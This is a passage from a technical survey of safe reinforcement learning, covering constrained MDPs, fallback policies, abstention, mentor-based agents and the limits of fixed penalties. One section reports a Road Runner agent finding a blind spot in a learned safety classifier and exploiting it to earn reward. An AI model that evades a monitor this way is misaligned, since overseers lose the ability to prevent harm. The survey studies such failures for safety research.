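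With high probability, no policy used in the K episodes exceeds the limit, and the regret compared with the best feasible policy grows as √K. The regret bound is inversely proportional to the gap between the limit and the cost of the known, careful policy. If that policy crashed in 3% of episodes instead of 1%, the gap would halve and the main part of the bound would double.

The proof requires the agent to repeat the careful policy for a very long time before it can try anything else. In a tiny environment with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, and with a failure probability of 5%, the paper's formula requires about 1.4 billion episodes of the careful policy, even if every episode passes through the same five state-action pairs. The theorem shows that an agent can learn at the usual √K rate without violations, but constants this large make the algorithm impractical.

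Liu and colleagues also offer a Lagrangian method for a designer who knows that some policy achieves a certain cost below the limit, but not which policy. The method starts with a stricter limit and relaxes it over time, and its total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts. But cautious episodes cancel violations in this total, so the method doesn't guarantee that any particular policy is within the limit.

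*A Safe Exploration Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2025) presents a method that keeps every policy within the limit without a model or simulator. It uses a log barrier, log(d − J_C), where d is the limit and J_C is the policy's cost. As the cost approaches the limit, this term falls towards minus infinity, so small enough updates never cross the limit. The number of samples needed to get within ε of the best return grows as 1/ε⁶, compared with about 1/ε⁴ for a comparable method that may break the limit during training. Halving ε therefore takes 64 times as many samples instead of 16.

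### A fallback policy that can take over

Designers often have a cautious policy, obtained from a simulator or old data, that works safely but not very well. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) use such a policy as a fallback while the agent learns a better one. Their algorithm is SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL).

The agent learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, along with an uncertainty σ. Any model whose predictions stay within a certain multiple of σ of the learned model's predictions counts as plausible. In the theory, the set of plausible models contains the true dynamics with high probability. The experiments use several neural networks as the learned model, and σ measures how much their predictions differ.

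Before each action, SOOPER estimates what would happen if the agent took it and the fallback policy handled everything afterwards. Ideally it would use the worst plausible model, but finding that model is intractable. It uses the predicted dynamics and adds a surcharge to the cost at each step:

Q_c(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ (cost + λₚ · σ)]

The weight λₚ sets the degree of pessimism, and the theorem gives a value that makes Q_c an upper bound on the true expected cost. The agent may take its own action at step t if

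(discounted cost so far) + γᵗ · Q_c(s, a) < d

Otherwise the fallback policy chooses the action. Here is an example for a race car with a limit of 25, without discounting:

| Situation | Cost so far | Predicted further cost | Surcharge | Total | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar straight | 10 | 8 | 4 | 22 | Learned policy |
| Unfamiliar corner | 10 | 8 | 9 | 27 | Fallback |
| Same corner after more laps | 10 | 8 | 3 | 21 | Learned policy |

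As long as the test passes, the fallback can still finish the episode within the limit on average, so the agent can go to places the fallback would avoid. The fallback takes over less often as the model improves.

The policy also has to learn when the fallback will take over. Wendl and colleagues train it inside the learned model, where a simulated episode ends as soon as the test fails and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the fallback would still have earned. Suppose the fallback would earn 12 points from the corner. A fast line through it would earn 30 but fails the test, and a slower line passes and earns 20. In the model, the agent gets 12 for the fast line and 20 for the slow one, so it learns the slow one. This acts like a penalty whose size depends on the fallback's performance, so nobody has to choose a penalty or adjust a multiplier. When Wendl and colleagues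 left out these early endings, the agent kept incurring high costs in two tasks because its training gave no signal that it was triggering the fallback.

The agent also gets a bonus in the model for visiting states and actions where σ, the model's uncertainty, is high. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such a bonus helps the agent find higher rewards. Here the data the agent gathers must also loosen the safety test, which the best policy may fail at first only because the model is uncertain. Data from a low-reward stretch of track may let the agent take a better line elsewhere. Older methods often began by enlarging the safe set without regard to reward, and the agent could perform arbitrarily badly during that phase. SOOPER enlarges the safe set while it pursues reward. In a task where a cart has to swing up a pole, a medium bonus gave the lowest regret, because the agent explored too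 little with a small bonus and too much with a large one.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost is within the limit in every one of N episodes, and that the total regret is at most on the order of

Γ^3.5 · √N

Γ is the *information gain*, which measures how much the data can reveal about the dynamics. It grows slowly if the dynamics are very smooth. The bound on the average regret shrinks only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N, so the theorem is of little use for rough dynamics. The proof also assumes known smoothness constants and a fallback that meets the limit under every model plausible at the start. The fallback's expected cost must also be no higher than the best policy's from every state, including states the fallback would never enter by itself.

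### From simulation to a real race car

In the main experiments, Wendl and colleagues trained a fallback policy in one simulator and continued training in another with different physics, such as a longer pole or weaker motors. The five tasks involved a cart with a pole, a two-legged walker, a humanoid, a robot navigating among hazards, and a race car. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training in all five tasks, and in each it performed at least as well as any competing method that also met the limit. When the agent saw the cart and pole only through small greyscale images, SOOPER also met the limit and came close to the best possible return.

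They then trained a remote-controlled race car on a real track. The car made 60 decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres, despite delays in its motors and in the cameras that tracked it. The fallback came from a physics simulator that doesn't match the real car exactly. In five training runs with different random seeds, the car ended up with about twice the fallback's reward, and its average cost stayed within the limit. In another experiment on the car, the fallback came from 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, and SOOPER again improved on it within the limit.

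In these results, "safe" means that the expected total cost stays within a limit. The car may hit the tyres. At each step of contact, the cost is the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch costs almost nothing. Leaving the arena costs 1 per step. Because the limit applies to an expected total, an action with a 1% chance of a crash that costs 500 adds only 5 to the estimate and can pass the test. In the simulated tasks, each reported cost is an average over 128 episodes, which can hide individual episodes far above the limit. The guarantee for the average itself holds only with high probability and under the assumptions of the proof. Wendl and colleagues leave two problems for future work, limiting the probability of entering particular states and handling agents that never get a reset.

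The quality of the fallback mattered in another test, in which a robot had to find a goal half the usual size. Agents whose own policy started from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes. When the learned policy started from the earlier policy but the fallback only braked, the robot stayed within the limit. It learned more slowly, though, than with SOOPER's fallback, which could drive towards a larger goal. But a fallback can be useful without being good. In a navigation task, three fallbacks with different degrees of caution all led to near-optimal policies.

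### When the best policy is out of reach

A cautious agent may never find the best policy if reaching it means passing through states the agent can't certify as safe. In the parcel example, suppose the stack sways most at about 1.7 m/s and steadies again at higher speeds, so that 1.6 m/s has a margin of 11 degrees and all speeds from 1.9 m/s up are also safe. The robot stops increasing its speed at 1.5 m/s because it can't certify 1.6 m/s, even though that speed is safe. It therefore never gets evidence about 1.9 m/s, at which it would deliver parcels much faster.

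Sui and colleagues accept that no safe algorithm can be expected to find the global optimum, and they compare SafeOpt only with the best option it can safely reach. Their position is reasonable if tipping the stack is truly unacceptable. A robot that jumps to 1.9 m/s is taking a risk, even if the jump would have succeeded. A designer who wants it to take that risk doesn't want an absolute prohibition.

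The region can also stop growing because the designer knows too little. In SEE, the agent needs an upper bound on how sharply the dynamics can change, and a cautious designer will choose a high one. Yang and colleagues varied this bound for the double integrator:

| Assumed bound (true value 1.73) | Share of the true safe zone reached |
|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.1% |
| 2.50 | 0.8% |

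Overestimating the bound by 16% stopped the exploration almost immediately. The zone also shrank to almost nothing when Yang and colleagues removed the small patch of exactly known dynamics at the start. For the pendulum, a somewhat vaguer initial model cut the share from 52% to 10%. They recommend starting with a high bound and lowering it until the zone grows, but a bound below the true value removes the guarantee.

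Designers can also accept more risk. Shinde and colleagues let their robot narrow its confidence intervals whenever it ran out of places to explore. Its success rate in continuous spaces rose from 70% to 88%, but violations also rose, from 7% to 10%.

The objection has less force against methods with an average limit, whose theorems do compare the agent with the best feasible policy. These methods can use the slack in the limit to explore. Suppose that a crash ends the episode, so each episode can have at most one. The warehouse robot could then use an unknown policy in one episode out of 25 and the careful policy in the rest. Even if the unknown policy crashed every time, the average would be just under 0.05 crashes per episode. Liu and colleagues' method can use slack in this way because its linear programme can choose policies that act at random. SOOPER's test would keep rejecting an unfamiliar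 action, but its proof assumes a fallback that, unlike one that only brakes, adds some randomness to its actions and so occasionally tries every action available.

Liu and colleagues' theorem no longer applies when the limit is zero, because there is no slack. The parcel robot has a limit of zero, since its stack must never tip. It could still get past the gap if someone who had driven such a load at 1.9 m/s told the designer that this speed was safe. The designer could then add the speed to the seed set, and SafeOpt would grow a second region around it.

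## The case for asking for help or holding back

An agent can ask for advice while it works instead of relying only on what its designer knew beforehand. Some researchers think that in unfamiliar conditions it should ask what to do, or do nothing if there is nobody to ask, rather than experiment.

### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a right answer in an exam earns 1 point, a blank earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where the examiner picks t between 0 and 1. A student who is right with probability c can expect this score from answering:

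c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

The result is positive only when c is greater than t, so the student should answer if their confidence exceeds t and otherwise leave the question blank. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A student who is 95% sure can expect to gain 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 points by answering, and one who is 85% sure can expect to lose 0.5.

Conversely, a penalty of P implies a threshold of P/(1 + P). If a risky short cut earns the warehouse robot one extra parcel and a crash carries a penalty of 100, the robot should take the short cut only when it is more than 99% sure of not crashing. The rule therefore amounts to a fixed penalty with the option of doing nothing.

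*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the rule to language models, which often state plausible falsehoods instead of answering "I don't know". Most tests of these models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This amounts to t = 0, so guessing never lowers a model's score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper lists use such grading. The paper proposes stating t and the penalty in the question, so that the same model can guess when a guess is wanted and hold back when errors are serious.

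Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on four leading models from 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 (t = 0.75 and 0.9), all four had negative scores and would have done better by never answering. The rule depends on an accurate c, and these models were overconfident. The paper also tested a simple check in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this check reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would leave it out. When the question stated the penalty, the check raised the score.

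Training a model to follow a stated threshold proved harder than writing down the reward. In an earlier attempt, researchers varied the threshold t from question to question, but the model's behaviour hardly changed. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this to the learning algorithm, which samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the responses are wrong and half abstain. The rewards are −1 and 0 at t = 0.5, and −9 and 0 at t = 0.9. After this normalisation, both pairs become −1 and +1, so the size of the penalty has no effect. It matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

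He and colleagues removed the division. The largest penalties could then dominate training, so they gradually scaled down the rewards for high values of t. By the end, a right answer at t = 0.9 earned 0.1 and a wrong one lost 0.9, which left the threshold unchanged. As t rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which a small model trained this way abstained rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. These figures are averages over eight benchmarks. Averaged over the targets, the model's accuracy did not fall short on school mathematics, but it was 38 percentage points too low on a test of obscure facts.

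*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) omits the threshold t from the question given to the model. The model states its confidence p, and the user compares p with t afterwards. Averaging a rescaled version of the reward over all thresholds gives 1 − (1 − p)² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. The model then earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.40.

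In both methods, the model learns from questions with known answers, where mistakes are harmless. A robot in a new building has no known answers to learn from, and what it chooses also affects which situations it faces next.

### A person who blocks dangerous actions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch every frame while an agent learned to play Atari games, slowed down to give the person time to react. When the agent chose an action the person judged catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the researchers used the person's decisions to train an image classifier, the Blocker, which took over supervision for another 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed. They set it to miss as few catastrophic actions as possible, even though this meant blocking some harmless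 ones.

Since losing an Atari game harms nobody, they chose certain events to count as catastrophes:

| Game | Catastrophe | Outcome with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle gets close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

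Without supervision, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. All three kinds of catastrophe can be averted at the last moment, so the person supervising only had to recognise immediate danger. Supervising a fast car is harder, because the person has to step in while the car is still in a viable state, meaning one from which it can avoid failure.

Another agent received penalties but no blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, its penalty was larger than any reward it could earn in an episode, yet it never stopped causing catastrophes. The Pong agent kept forgetting what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The Blocker prevents harm from such lapses because it stays in place permanently. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers attached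 it to other agents, including one they had trained to seek out catastrophes.

In Road Runner, the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying Level 1. An early Blocker prevented this for 16 million frames. The agent then found a spot in the top right corner where the Blocker failed to detect the danger, and it died there almost as often as an unsupervised agent. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the training labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. A classifier that is reliable on recorded play may therefore fail when an agent can earn more reward by getting past it.

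The labour is the other difficulty. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as:

time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took a little over four hours of watching, at 0.8 seconds per observation and one attempt every 166 observations. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Had the agent been that careful from the start, collecting the 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall from, the researchers estimate at least a year. They conclude that their version of the method would not scale to more complex environments.

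### Asking when there is something to learn

The person spends much of that time watching plainly harmless actions. If the agent could detect when it needed help, the person could do something else the rest of the time. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) designed such an agent, called Mentee, in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Whenever Mentee decides to explore, it lets a mentor choose the actions.

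Mentee assigns a probability to each environment it might be in and to each policy its mentor might be following, and it updates these probabilities as it observes more. The *information gain* from a stretch of mentoring is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities after the stretch and those before it. Mentee calculates the gain it can expect from stretches of every length m, and defers to the mentor with probability

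β = Σₘ Σₖ [1/(m²(m + 1))] · min(1, ηV/m)

V is the expected gain from m steps of mentoring, as calculated k steps ago, for k from 0 to m − 1. Including recent values of V keeps β up long enough to give the mentor a chance to complete the m steps. The designer sets η, and a higher value makes Mentee defer more. The weights add up to 1, so β can't exceed 1. When Mentee doesn't defer, it takes the action with the highest expected return under its current beliefs.

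Cohen and colleagues prove that β tends to zero and that Mentee's expected future return eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. It would gain an infinite amount if β kept returning above some fixed level. Once Mentee has little left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict what the mentor's policy would earn, and would change its own plan if that plan were earning less.

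Mentee was tested on a 10 by 10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that fell into a trap received a reward of −30 on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. It earned more reward than the mentor, and more than three agents that explored on their own until they fell into traps.

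The theorem compares Mentee with the mentor from wherever Mentee currently is. The guarantee therefore holds even if Mentee enters a trap while following its own plan, because the mentor could do no better from inside the trap. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe, and that Mentee may still reach a state of destruction because it generalises badly. The full version is also an idealisation, because it considers every computable environment. The grid version only had to learn what each square contained and which moves the mentor might make there.

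They consider blocking better if the mentor can recognise every risky action, since it interferes less with the agent. But a mentor may avoid a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions only because it would never occur to them, and then fail to recognise the danger when an agent begins it.

### Matching the mentor from the same start

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter comparison. The agent and the mentor start in the same state and each runs for T steps without resets. If the agent falls into a trap that the mentor would have avoided, the agent's regret includes all the reward it misses from then on. At any step, the agent can ask to see which action the mentor would take. It gets no other feedback, not even rewards.

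Under their assumptions, the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks both tend to zero as T grows. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but the agent is only guaranteed to approach the mentor's performance.

With infinitely many possible states, the agent may never see the same state twice, so it has to apply advice from one state to another. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*. Write s for the current state, s′ for a state where the agent has asked, π(s) for the mentor's action in s, and μ for the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The assumption is that

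|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L · distance(s, s′)

The action that the mentor chose in a similar state is therefore almost as safe as the one the mentor would choose now. The paper's example is a spot on an X-ray, where a size of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, measuring distance by size alone breaks the assumption, and a suitable measure has to place the two spots far apart. The agent only needs to find the distance from its current state to the nearest relevant state where it has asked for help, and doesn't need to know L.

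The proof turns an algorithm for an easy problem into one for the hard problem in three steps, called reductions.

The method adapts a standard algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and finds out after every step whether it was right. The standard algorithm can take a weighted vote among candidate policies, then lower the weight of those that were wrong. The new version asks the mentor at random, about k times in T steps, and learns only from those answers. Its expected number of errors is at most T/k times the original algorithm's limit for k steps.

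**From predicting to avoiding catastrophe.** The predictor proposes an action. The agent then looks for a state within distance ε where it had asked for help because the situation was unfamiliar, and where the mentor chose that same action. If it finds one, it follows the proposal. Otherwise, it asks and does what the mentor would do. Each wrong prediction that passes this check adds at most Lε to the risk, so the total added risk is at most Lε times the number of errors. A smaller ε lowers this bound but makes the agent ask more often.

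The total risk has to shrink because even a small risk per step adds up. An agent with a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe on each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, had already set this goal and proved a similar result for one particular algorithm, but without considering reward.

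**From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.** This reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. The agent can earn less than the mentor by reaching worse states or by choosing worse actions in the states it reaches. Since the agent never observes rewards or risks, its behaviour doesn't depend on them, and the bound on added risk holds for every μ that satisfies the assumption. Plaut and colleagues let μ represent the chances of moving to particular states, and conclude that the agent's states are distributed almost like the mentor's and that its total regret is at most T + 1 times the bound on added risk.

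With suitable choices of k and ε, the regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions of the state. The theorem also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that standard algorithms can learn when mistakes are harmless.

### Holding back with nobody to ask

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, remove the mentor because it may be impractical to give every deployed system a human supervisor. Their agent already has a policy that works well in familiar conditions. At each step it receives an input, drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and either abstains for a reward of 0 or *commits* to the policy. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower limit.

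An input's distance from the origin, a point that stands for fully familiar conditions, measures how unfamiliar it is. Committing at the origin earns a positive reward, and the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. At distance R, committing therefore loses less than L · R on average. The agent sets up a *trusted region* of radius ln T around the origin and divides it into small cubes, or bins, with sides of length w. It then follows three rules:

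- Outside the trusted region, always abstain.
- Inside it, abstain if (average reward so far in this bin) + (margin for uncertainty) + L√n · w is below zero.
- Otherwise commit, and use the reward to update the bin's average.

The term L√n · w accounts for differences in reward within a bin. Suppose it is 0.1, and the agent has averaged −2 in a bin after four attempts, with an uncertainty margin of 2.4. The sum is +0.5, so the agent commits again. After nine attempts with the same average, the margin has fallen to 1.6 and the sum is −0.3, so the agent abstains in that bin from then on.

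Inside the trusted region, the agent is optimistic. It commits on its first visit to every bin and continues until the evidence rules the bin out. Its caution comes from the radius, which limits how bad a single mistake can be. When T is a million steps, ln T is 13.8, so a mistake loses at most a little over 13.8 times L on average. The radius grows with T, so an agent with a longer run accepts larger single losses. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable in an absolute sense, because any fixed loss becomes unimportant over a long enough run. But a longer planned run doesn't make a crash more acceptable for a robot that a single crash would destroy.

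They prove that the expected regret is at most on the order of

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T)

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The first part comes from learning inside the trusted region, and the second is the reward lost by abstaining outside it. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the average regret per step tends to zero, but this can be slow when far-off inputs are common. If the chance of an input at distance R or more is 1/R, the agent abstains outside the region on about 7% of a million steps, and it takes a million million steps to halve that share.

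### What caution costs

Saunders and colleagues' estimates show how expensive a mentor can be. In Plaut and colleagues' method, the cost depends heavily on the number of dimensions, because the agent has to ask in enough places to cover the state space. The table ignores the constants in their bound on the number of questions:

| Dimensions of the state | Steps with a question, in a million-step run | Increase in run length that halves this share |
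|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 16 times |
| 2 | 10% | 64 times |
| 10 | 53% | 4 million times |
| 32 | 81% | 7 × 10¹⁹ times |

The four-legged robot from the experiments on constrained policies has a state of 32 numbers, so an agent controlling it with this method would need its mentor almost constantly. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest starting with recorded data so the agent doesn't have to ask for help across the whole state space. The method also assumes that the agent can measure perfectly how similar two states are, but detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is an open problem.

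Liaw and Plaut's agent saves the mentor's time, but its bound has the same problem. An agent that always abstains loses at most 1 per step. With the constants and L + σ² set to 1, the first part of the bound drops below 1 per step only after about 24 million steps in one dimension and about 10²⁰ in two. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but the theorem guarantees little for runs of realistic length.

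Holding back also works only when doing nothing is safe. A parked warehouse robot harms nobody, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard. Such a car needs a fallback policy that can bring it to a safe place, and a human driver may not be able to take over in time.

An agent that asks for help learns the mentor's action, but one that abstains doesn't learn what acting would have led to. Liaw and Plaut's agent therefore abstains outside the trusted region for the whole run, even if its policy would work perfectly there. They suggest that good results in one bin could justify extending the trusted region around that bin, much as SafeOpt extends its safe set.

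## Can a fixed penalty replace a limit?

A delivery robot can take either of two routes. The fast route earns 10 points per trip, but the robot crashes on 20% of fast trips. The slow route earns 4 points per trip, and the robot never crashes on it. The designer allows crashes on up to 5% of trips.

The robot does best within this limit if it chooses between the routes at random. If it takes the fast route with probability q, it crashes on 0.2q of its trips, so q can be at most 0.25. At q = 0.25, it earns an average of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5 points per trip, compared with 4 if it always takes the slow route.

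Suppose the designer replaces the limit with a penalty of P for each crash. The fast route then scores 10 − 0.2P on average, and the slow route scores 4.

| Penalty | Always fast | Fast a quarter of the time | Always slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 4.2 | 4.05 | 4 |
| 30 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 31 | 3.8 | 3.95 | 4 |

The robot always goes fast if the penalty is below 30 and always goes slow if it is above 30. At exactly 30, both choices score the same, so the robot could go fast every time and crash on a fifth of its trips. The mixture's score is a weighted average of the scores for always going fast and always going slow, so no fixed penalty can make the mixture score higher than both.

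The tie falls at a penalty of 30 whatever the limit is. With a limit of 1%, the robot should go fast on 5% of its trips, and with a limit of 15%, on 75%. A designer who has found the exact penalty therefore still has to tell the robot how often it may crash. *Safe Value Functions* has a similar example with a single risky action, which the agent should take 10% of the time. Only a penalty of 10 is compatible with that, but at that penalty an agent that always fails scores as well as one that never fails.

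Learning agents can react just as abruptly. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) trained an agent to reach a goal while avoiding lava. With a fixed lava penalty added to the reward, even the smallest weight tried, 0.01, brought lava visits close to the minimum. Part of this sudden drop came from the learning algorithm. In a test that also penalized battery use, applying the weights to the advantages (how much better an outcome is than expected) instead of the rewards led to more lava visits at weights up to 0.5.

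### The scalarization fallacy

An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic optimal policy. A random choice between two actions is worth the average of their values, so the agent loses nothing by always taking the better one. In a constrained problem, all the agent's risks count towards the same limit, and the best policy may have to randomise.

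If we plot each policy as a point, with its crash rate on the horizontal axis and its return on the vertical axis, the points fill a polygon with a deterministic policy at every corner, because both quantities are weighted sums of occupancies. An agent with a fixed penalty ends up at a corner, or anywhere along an edge if there is a tie. A limit cuts the polygon with a vertical line, and the best point on that line often lies partway along an edge. The agent needs very little randomness to reach that point, since with n limits some optimal policy randomises in at most n states. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) takes this result from Altman's book.

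The best policy can also depend on where the agent starts. If the robot faces the choice of route in only half its episodes and runs no risk in the others, it can go fast half the time and still meet the limit. The penalty that makes it indifferent between the routes is still 30.

A designer who knows the best multiplier can still fail to get the best policy by fixing it, subtracting the weighted cost from the reward and giving the agent an ordinary problem. Szepesvári calls the belief that this works the scalarization fallacy, and *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) uses the same name. The best multiplier does give the right value. With λ = 30, the Lagrangian J − λ(J_C − 0.05) is 5.5 for every mixture of the two routes, which is also what the best policy within the limit earns. But because every mixture scores the same, the designer can't use the Lagrangian at λ = 30 to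 pick out that policy.

Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move equally often at random, Alice breaks even, even if she always plays rock. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper. Only playing each move equally often at random protects her against any change he makes. In the constrained problem, the imaginary opponent who sets the multiplier λ takes Bob's place. If the robot always goes fast, the opponent raises λ. If it always goes slow, the opponent lowers λ to zero, and the Lagrangian falls from 5.5 to 4. If it goes fast exactly a quarter of the time, changing λ doesn't affect the Lagrangian.

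Moskovitz and colleagues fixed the multiplier at the average of its final values from earlier training runs in five simulated control tasks. The agents finished with lower scores than those trained with ReLOAD, which keeps adjusting both the policy and the multiplier. The average is only an estimate of the best multiplier, so its error may partly explain the lower scores.

A designer can get a mixture from a fixed penalty by adding an entropy bonus like the one Müller and colleagues use. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, had already used such a bonus to prove that the policy itself converges to the best one that stays within the limit. If the bonus equals the entropy of the robot's choice, a penalty of about 35.5 makes the quarter mixture its single best policy. The designer still has to find this penalty,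 which depends on the limit and the scale of the rewards. With a penalty of 30, the robot would take each route half the time and crash on 10% of its trips.

### A task that no weighting can describe

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that fixed weights can fail even in a simple task without crashes. An agent moves between a hub and two regions. From the hub it must go to a region, and from a region it can stay or return to the hub. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much time as possible at the hub. If it chooses each move by tossing a fair coin, it spends a third of its time in each of the three places, which is the best it can do.

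To describe this task with a single reward, the designer can give 1 point for each step at the hub and w₁ or w₂ points for each step in a region. The weights fall into four cases:

- If w₁ and w₂ differ, the agent neglects the region with the lower weight, since it could always earn more in the other.
- If they are equal and below 1, the agent returns to the hub whenever it can and spends half its time there. The regions share the other half, so at least one of them gets a quarter or less.
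- If they are equal and above 1, the agent goes to one region and stays there.
- If both are 1, the agent earns 1 point per step whatever it does, so every policy is optimal.

The best policy is optimal only in the last case, where the agent can learn nothing about the task from the reward. The multipliers in that case are the ones that solve the dual problem, so learning them doesn't help either.

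### Giving the agent the multiplier

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by making the multiplier part of the agent's state. The agent trains on many combinations of state and multiplier, and an ordinary learning algorithm finds the best policy for each multiplier. In use, the agent starts with a multiplier of zero and updates it by the usual Lagrangian rule for as long as it runs.

Suppose the delivery robot updates λ after every trip with a learning rate η of 20. A trip without a crash lowers λ by 20 × 0.05 = 1, and a crash raises it by 20 × 0.95 = 19. The robot goes fast when λ is below 30 and slow when it is above. After a crash it usually goes slow until λ drops below 30, and then goes fast until it crashes again. It takes 19 safe trips to offset each crash, so on average the robot crashes on one trip in twenty and goes fast on five in twenty, which is the quarter that the limit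 allows.

The robot gets this result without choosing at random, because λ keeps track of how far the robot is over or under the limit. Sootla and colleagues add the remaining budget to the state, which has a similar effect within a single episode.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent meets its requirements in the long run with probability 1, and that its average reward is at most ηB²/2 below the best possible. B is the largest difference on any step between a signal and its required average. They assume that some policy exceeds every requirement by a margin, and that the agent's estimates are unbiased. For the delivery robot, the bound is 9 points when η = 20, which is more than the 5.5 points the robot could earn. When η = 0.1, the bound is only 0.045, but λ takes about 2,000 trips to climb from zero to 30. The robot goes fast on all of these trips and crashes about 400 times,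 whereas the limit would allow 100 crashes. A designer could avoid most of these crashes by starting λ near 30.

In a simulated test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four areas. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The task had no other reward, so the test didn't show how much reward the method gives up.

The standard Lagrangian method also switches between policies, but it has to relearn its policy each time the multiplier crosses a threshold. In the task with the hub, relearning took about 8,000 rounds of training, during which the multiplier kept growing. An agent that already has a policy for every multiplier can switch immediately.

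### When the limit is zero

If the limit is zero crashes, the robot should always take the slow route instead of mixing routes. Any penalty above 30 makes it do so.

| Limit on crashes | Best share of fast trips | Points per trip | Fixed penalties that lead to this policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 4 | Any above 30 |
| 1% | 5% | 4.3 | None |
| 5% | 25% | 5.5 | None |
| 15% | 75% | 8.5 | None |
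| 20% or more | 100% | 10 | Any below 30 |

*Safe Value Functions* explains why a limit of zero is a special case. Costs are never negative, so the average cost can be zero only if the agent never fails, and the agent can't make up for a risk in one place by being careful in another. It therefore faces an ordinary decision problem restricted to viable states. That problem has a deterministic solution, and a large enough finite penalty keeps the agent in those states. Moskovitz and colleagues also make an exception for limits at either extreme, because the agent then has to consider only one of the two signals.

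The theorem in *Safe Value Functions* covers deterministic systems, but a short argument extends the result to noisy ones with finitely many states and actions, provided that some policy never fails. Such a system has finitely many deterministic policies, so those that sometimes fail have a lowest expected cost κ, which is above zero. Any penalty larger than

(R_free − R_safe)/κ

gives all of them a lower score than the best safe policy. R_free and R_safe are again the best returns with costs ignored and without any failures. Mixing policies doesn't help, since a mixture can't score higher than the best policy in it. For the two routes, the formula gives (10 − 4)/0.2 = 30, the exact threshold.

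If the agent can adjust its risk continuously, κ may be zero. Suppose the robot can choose any crash rate x and earns 4 + 10√x points. Its best crash rate under a penalty P is 25/P². Raising the penalty from 30 to 100 reduces the rate from 2.8% to 0.25%, but no finite penalty brings it to zero.

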